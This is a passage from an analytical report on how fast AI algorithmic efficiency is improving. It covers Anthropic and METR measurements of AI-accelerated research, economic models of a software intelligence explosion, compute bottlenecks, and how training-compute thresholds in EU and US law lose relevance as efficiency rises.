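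Amodei compared his guess with a rate of 1.68 times a year that his team at OpenAI had published in 2020, which is the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers. He thought progress had probably sped up since, and that the older figure left out gains in hardware and in how efficiently models run on it. Elsewhere in the essay he uses the same factor of 4 for the yearly fall in training costs, so his figure seems to include some gains from better chips. If chip performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, removing that gain would leave a factor of about 3.1.

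The essay also contains a rough check that depends on inside knowledge. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. DeepSeek gave a cost of about $6 million for its V3 model. On Amodei's trend, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be about twofold behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, and such a model should have been about 8 times cheaper. If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was 3 to 8 times cheaper, which fits the trend. But Sonnet's exact cost is secret and the twofold gap is Amodei's own judgement, so the comparison cannot distinguish a fourfold annual rate from a threefold one. Amodei was also arguing that DeepSeek had made no unique breakthrough, and a fast background rate of progress supports that argument.

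### The double-counting objection

Steven Byrnes suspects that some of these multipliers are really growth in hardware or compute. One of his examples in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. A company runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then buys more, and the extra traffic between chips lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software to bring utilisation back to 60%, which the company might record as a multiplier of 1.5. But if the company had doubled its chips, it would now be performing twice as many operations as at the start, as expected from twice as many chips at the same utilisation. An analyst who multiplied the doubling by 1.5 would report a threefold gain in effective compute, although the true gain was twofold.

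In another of his examples, engineers adapt the training method to a new chip that can work with less precise numbers, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The company may call this an algorithmic improvement, but outsiders have already counted it as cheaper hardware.

Byrnes became suspicious because algorithms improving fourfold each year would have improved about 16,000-fold in the seven years that Amodei had been working on Transformers, which looked too large. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms contributed less than a factor of 10 from 2018 onwards. Work on utilisation can't make up the difference, because its gains have an upper limit.

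Some commenters replied that Amodei might have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years. Byrnes answered that the essay still implies a gain of at least about 3,000-fold. He did change other parts of his account after criticism, raising his guess for learning algorithms from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10 and putting methods for handling long texts in a separate category, whose value he could not estimate.

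The commenters' point is stronger than Byrnes allows. If the yearly rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over the seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold, well short of 3,000. That is still far more than 10-fold, but better data and long-text methods could explain part of the gap, and Byrnes accepts that Amodei may have included both. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much double counting remains, because Amodei did not publish a list of the multipliers. Anyone who multiplies his 4 by a separate estimate of growth in chips or hardware efficiency may therefore count the same gain twice. The same caution applies when the Epoch AI newsletter cites Amodei to support its own estimates, which cover only training compute.

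### Anthropic's measures of AI's contribution

In 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on how much its Claude models help build their successors. The simplest is the share of code Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production. It may be too low, because the system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude are generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

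The typical engineer was also merging 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the two figures together show why. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the typical engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to write more by hand now than they did before they had Claude, so either many of the lines not attributed to Claude were not written by people, or a line of code no longer represents the same amount of work.

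The speed-up task is better controlled. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

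Claude has clearly become much better at this kind of work, but training at Anthropic did not become 52 times as efficient. The size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and specialists have already worked on the company's main training code for years. Anthropic warns against treating the speed-up as a gain in real training. The task also measures running time, which can fall without any saving in FLOP.

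The third measure, the R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as engineering. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow how much of the work AI performs. The index rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI and described by Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI has no part in the task. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

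Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to have them checked externally. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company believes other laboratories could produce the same index with outside validation.

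A share of work is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% represented staff time and Claude reduced that time to nothing, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Claude's share can also grow through extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

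These three measures describe an input to research. They don't measure the rate of algorithmic progress, because none of them compares the compute needed to reach the same capability at two dates. How much progress this input produces depends on whether the extra work leads to better training methods, which depends partly on choosing the right experiments.

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research investigation. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers was known to have taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move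 was a strong one, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap a method closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of commercial size. An idea for saving compute would also have to work at that scale before it counted as frontier progress.

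### Testing for a doubled pace

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, come closer to measuring a rate. In them, Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It plots the scores of successive models over time on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the slope up to October 2025 with the slope since. If the later slope were twice the earlier one, the company would now be making as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

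METR made its own estimate after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its findings appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the result with those in two system cards:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
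|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, later | about 1.7 times |
| METR, index scores including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Without these unreleased models, the data could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it. Such a jump might come from one good idea or one large training run, while a steeper slope suggests that the company is improving its models faster than before.

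The slope can't show what caused the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR regards the 80% figure as very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions.

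On these central figures, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. The acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 to the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the 95% interval and 2.4 at the top, so the evidence doesn't settle whether AI alone doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the report and Anthropic's safety policy show that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

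METR gave several reasons why the true change could be smaller, including that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low for the period ahead if AI takes over more of the research. The next section discusses whether such a speed-up would sustain itself.

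A doubled slope on a capability index is also different from a doubled rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues calculated that the leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.25 from more compute and 0.30 from better methods, the latter equivalent to a sixfold gain in efficiency. If the total rose to 1.9 times its old rate while compute kept growing as before, better methods would have to supply about 0.79 units a year. If extra compute were still worth the same, that would be an efficiency gain of about 110-fold a year. These figures describe the whole field, and Anthropic's may differ. Even so, a result this large suggests that the index exaggerates the improvement, that the value of extra compute has changed, or that some of the gain comes from compute the equation leaves out.

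### How far outsiders can check METR's result

METR saw training data, compute figures and scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say which of them depended on the removed material. It acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

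Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

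METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. This is a good reason to take METR's estimate more seriously than a company's own figure, but another group still couldn't reproduce the estimate.

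### What researchers inside the companies believe

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have considered the question carefully.

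By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as fast on average. This was double the estimate from a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The answers could still be consistent with the index. If AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

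Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had based its finding about Claude's research abilities mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said the report neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's own studies had found that people answer such questions inaccurately and that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

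Informed outsiders have instead underestimated how much AI speeds up research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. All of these are estimates of AI's effect on research. The inside evidence on the pace of algorithmic progress itself is still mainly Amodei's guess.

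### OpenAI's research tasks and the Codex code

OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can carry out deep learning research by March 2028, and has said it is "making strong progress". However, Naam interprets internal data from OpenAI as showing that the research tasks AI completes are much shorter than METR's chart would suggest. This evidence is closer to actual research than a benchmark is, but it depends on which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

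The code of Codex, OpenAI's software for AI-assisted programming, is public, so outsiders can study how it changes without relying on the company's account. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa examined contributions to it for Epoch AI. They found that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, a contributor merged code that would have taken a very high level of effort. A year later, the figure was about 8%.

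Lee and Kwa interpret the increase as a sign that AI is helping. The fourfold increase covers only the contributors' most demanding days, so it does not show that their total output quadrupled. A change in the team or in the stage of the project could also have contributed. Codex is a tool for writing software, so faster work on it shows that AI speeds up engineering at OpenAI, but not that the company is finding more efficient ways to train models.

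## Models of AI systems speeding up algorithmic research

If the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research were strong enough, years of progress could happen in months or less, even without new hires or chips. Researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI automates AI research, the loop could overcome the diminishing returns that usually slow research down.

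Automated AI research could start with an enormous workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated its size from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. The team allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models.

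### The growth model

Most analyses use a model from the economics of innovation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the total amount of research done so far:

A = Rʳ

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling total research doubles efficiency if r is 1, raises it only 1.4-fold if r is 0.5, and raises it fourfold if r is 2. Returns tend to diminish because researchers can find each idea only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and data.

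Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research output is proportional to A. In suitable units:

dR/dt = A = Rʳ

If r is exactly 1, research and efficiency grow exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, efficiency rises in a straight line if r is 0.5. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after a finite time. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, so real progress would stop short of that. The model can't show how much progress would happen before then.

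Chan and colleagues use a version with two exponents, so that r = λ/β. A higher λ means progress speeds up more when more researchers work at once, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

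A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

### From the measured rate to r

If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Economists measure these rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, puts the growth of research input at 0.86 log points a year. This is based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency therefore has to grow more than 2.4-fold a year for r to exceed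 1:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Log points | r | Time until efficiency becomes infinite in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 0.86 | 1.0 | never |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 1.3 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.79 | 2.1 | 1.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.7 | 8 months |

The last column assumes that AI takes over all the research at once and that progress starts at the measured pace. The time is then 1 divided by the difference between the two growth rates. The gain of 3 times a year is the older pre-training estimate, 6 is the main estimate from capability scores, and 10 is Anson Ho's best guess. Ho's 80% interval, 2 to 50 times a year, gives an r between 0.8 and 4.5, so it includes both outcomes.

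The calculation assumes that staff are the only research input, that r would stay the same after AI took over, and that total research grows at the same rate as current staff numbers. If staff numbers grew more slowly before 2022, total research has grown by less than 0.86 log points a year and r is higher than the table shows.

Another problem is that most measured rates concern the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute each one uses while working. More efficient training makes these researchers better but doesn't increase their number. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

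Estimates for separate fields also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues, one for computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and two by Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
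| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed, which could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

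### More AI researchers or abler ones

The basic model treats a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could do the job of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, so raising it is like adding AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

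In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks, so each gets less. The returns to each kind of progress have to be above 1.

For efficiency, he combines four estimates:

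| Evidence | Log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed science score | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Retraining experiments, gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points, or about 2.5 times a year. Dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise the returns to about 1.26. None of the four estimates uses the capability scores of recent models, which gave the faster rates of 6 and 10 times a year. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the estimate based on running costs because these costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford, but it comes from a few open-weight models over a short period.

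He measures capability with METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that AI research hours are spread across short and long tasks as in METR's test suite. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He credits 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms; the rest would stop if compute stopped growing. The capability returns come to 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The spread of long tasks is a weak point because he fitted it to just 15 tasks longer than four hours. When he fitted it to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent was less than half as large, which would reduce the returns to about 1.4.

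Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

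The model doesn't include the compute that researchers need for experiments, and this need could prevent an explosion. It also treats AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency, although that ability could make an explosion more likely.

### Compute for experiments

AI companies hired more researchers in these years and also gave them far more compute. If that compute produced part of the progress, dividing by staff growth alone overstates r. Tadepalli cites a correction by Ho and Whitfill in which compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and grows by 1.3 log points a year. Total research input then grows by about 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. With efficiency gains of 3, 6 and 10 times a year, r falls to about 0.96, 1.6 and 2.0, respectively.

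These lower values apply only if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the number of experiments stays fixed and only the supply of AI researchers grows. Researchers account for a third of spending, so the simplest assumption is that they provide a third of the returns. That would make r about 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which is too low for an explosion even at the fastest of the three rates.

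Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity above 1 means that more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. When they measured compute by how many experiments at the scale of the leading models it could run, the elasticity was −0.10, in practice zero. On these estimates, whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute depends on how large experiments have to be.

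Between these extremes, a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up without preventing it. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists often use, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold, though that would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

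In the retraining experiments, the largest savings appeared only as training runs grew, which is a reason to expect large experiments to matter. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. Some improvements also need no experiments. Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates of r leave out post-training and better software around the model, which makes r look lower than it is. These replies make the strict bottleneck less likely, but none includes a measurement of how large experiments have to be.

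### If compute growth slows

The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-driven explosion. It also makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 50%. When the model also includes human researchers, the slowdown is about 45%.

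Their model implies that algorithmic progress raises efficiency by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. As in the estimate from capability scores, they used families of models, here Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. A tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and they converted the rest of the horizon's growth into an equivalent gain in efficiency. Unlike the older estimate of 3 times a year, this one includes post-training and measures progress on practical tasks. But it relies on only two families of models, and its interval is wide enough to include nearly every other estimate.

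They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028:

| Milestone | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years later than the trend |

The slowdown delays more distant milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it starts. The data weakly suggest that each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the last, which would make the delays even longer.

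Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind this forecast. At the pace reported in November 2026, AI systems would reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2027. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This too counts against a model in which compute drives all progress, although compute for experiments may have grown faster than compute for training.

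### Dividing the work

A company with millions of AI researchers also has to find useful work for all of them at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have. Standard growth models allow for some duplication but still assume that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

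Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join it, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, install them, test them and then start again. AI training also consists of steps that depend on earlier steps, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model may be more likely to duplicate work because they tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

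Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once, and the outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep pace with the growth in AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without raising it indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

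Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together, and he still thinks an explosion is likely.

Chan and colleagues accept that slow sequential work could limit progress. The most important example is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. Developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training instead, or shorten the run with more efficient methods, but it is unclear how far either approach can go. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about data, because AI systems can test changes to AI software quickly and learn from the results. They expect slower progress in biology, where tests take longer and cost more.

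### How strong the loop is now

The models so far mostly describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is today by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of better AI on research productivity, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

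They assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, so they set the returns to research at 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise productivity only about 1.5-fold, which is not yet enough to sustain the loop.

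This conclusion depends on the measured rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, roughly the current gain. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. However, research input may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the current gain has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

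By Amdahl's law, a strong feedback loop could still be brief if AI improves only some parts of the work. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such brief spurts of growth. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other valuable work, particularly work whose results are hard to check.

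### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Historical data can't easily separate the effects of researchers, compute and better ideas, because all three grew together. An experiment can change one while holding the others fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to research teams. If extra staff achieved little without extra compute, that would be direct evidence that compute is a bottleneck. The experiment would be expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers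 would be less reliable, since staff have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and a short, fixed time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the time short and fixed helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But NanoGPT models are tiny, so this experiment couldn't show whether improvements to the largest models must be tested at that scale.

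## Training-compute thresholds in law as efficiency rises

If AI systems speed up algorithmic research, laws based on training compute will go out of date sooner. These laws impose extra duties on developers whose models take more than a fixed number of FLOP to train, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

### The thresholds and their duties

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume that it does once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (official text, European Commission's *Article 51* page). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

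artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the extra duties. The developer has to evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce any systemic risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

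A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties end only if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The federal government revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. In California, any developer of a model above that threshold must publish basic information about it at release and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

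### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of "algorithmic improvements" or more efficient hardware. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission must first consult experts from every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

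In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking technological developments into account.

European governments have been discussing an update to the threshold since at least July 2025, when France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but ranks the criteria for systemic risk among the lower-priority items. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't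 committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

In late November 2026, the Commission's website still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, in a version of the Act that includes amendments up to 27 July. In the sixteen months since the first of these reports, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen about 4-fold at a rate of 3-fold a year, or about 20-fold at 10-fold a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

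### How quickly a threshold decays

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in 12 × ln 10 / ln g months. The table uses four of the competing estimates of g:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Months until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 50 |
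| 6 times | 15 | 31 |
| 10 times | 12 | 24 |
| 60 times | 7 | 13 |

The middle column shows how long it could take for a capability that first needed California's threshold amount of compute to appear in a model trained at the European threshold. At the fastest rate, a six-month objection period would take up most of that time.

The catch-up rate determines how long a training-compute threshold keeps covering a known capability. The threshold stops covering it when any developer can match it with less compute than the threshold, including by distilling an existing model. Frontier progress affects how soon the first model with that capability appears, but not how long others take to reproduce it with a smaller run.

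All these dates assume a constant rate, which becomes less plausible with each tenfold reduction. The first reduction may be quick because the first developer used more compute than it needed. Later ones may be slower because some methods save less in small training runs, as the Transformer did in the retraining experiments. The rate also varies between tasks, and a small model that matches an older one on benchmarks may not match it at the dangerous task. The table is therefore more useful for deciding when regulators should review a threshold than for choosing the new number.

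Some models above the European threshold have been matched by models below it much sooner than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with more compute than the threshold, while the updated DeepSeek-R1, which matched it about three months later, used less than half the threshold. Better algorithms may not explain the whole difference, but a regulator who relied only on compute would have treated the two models differently whatever the cause.

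### Should the threshold go up or down?

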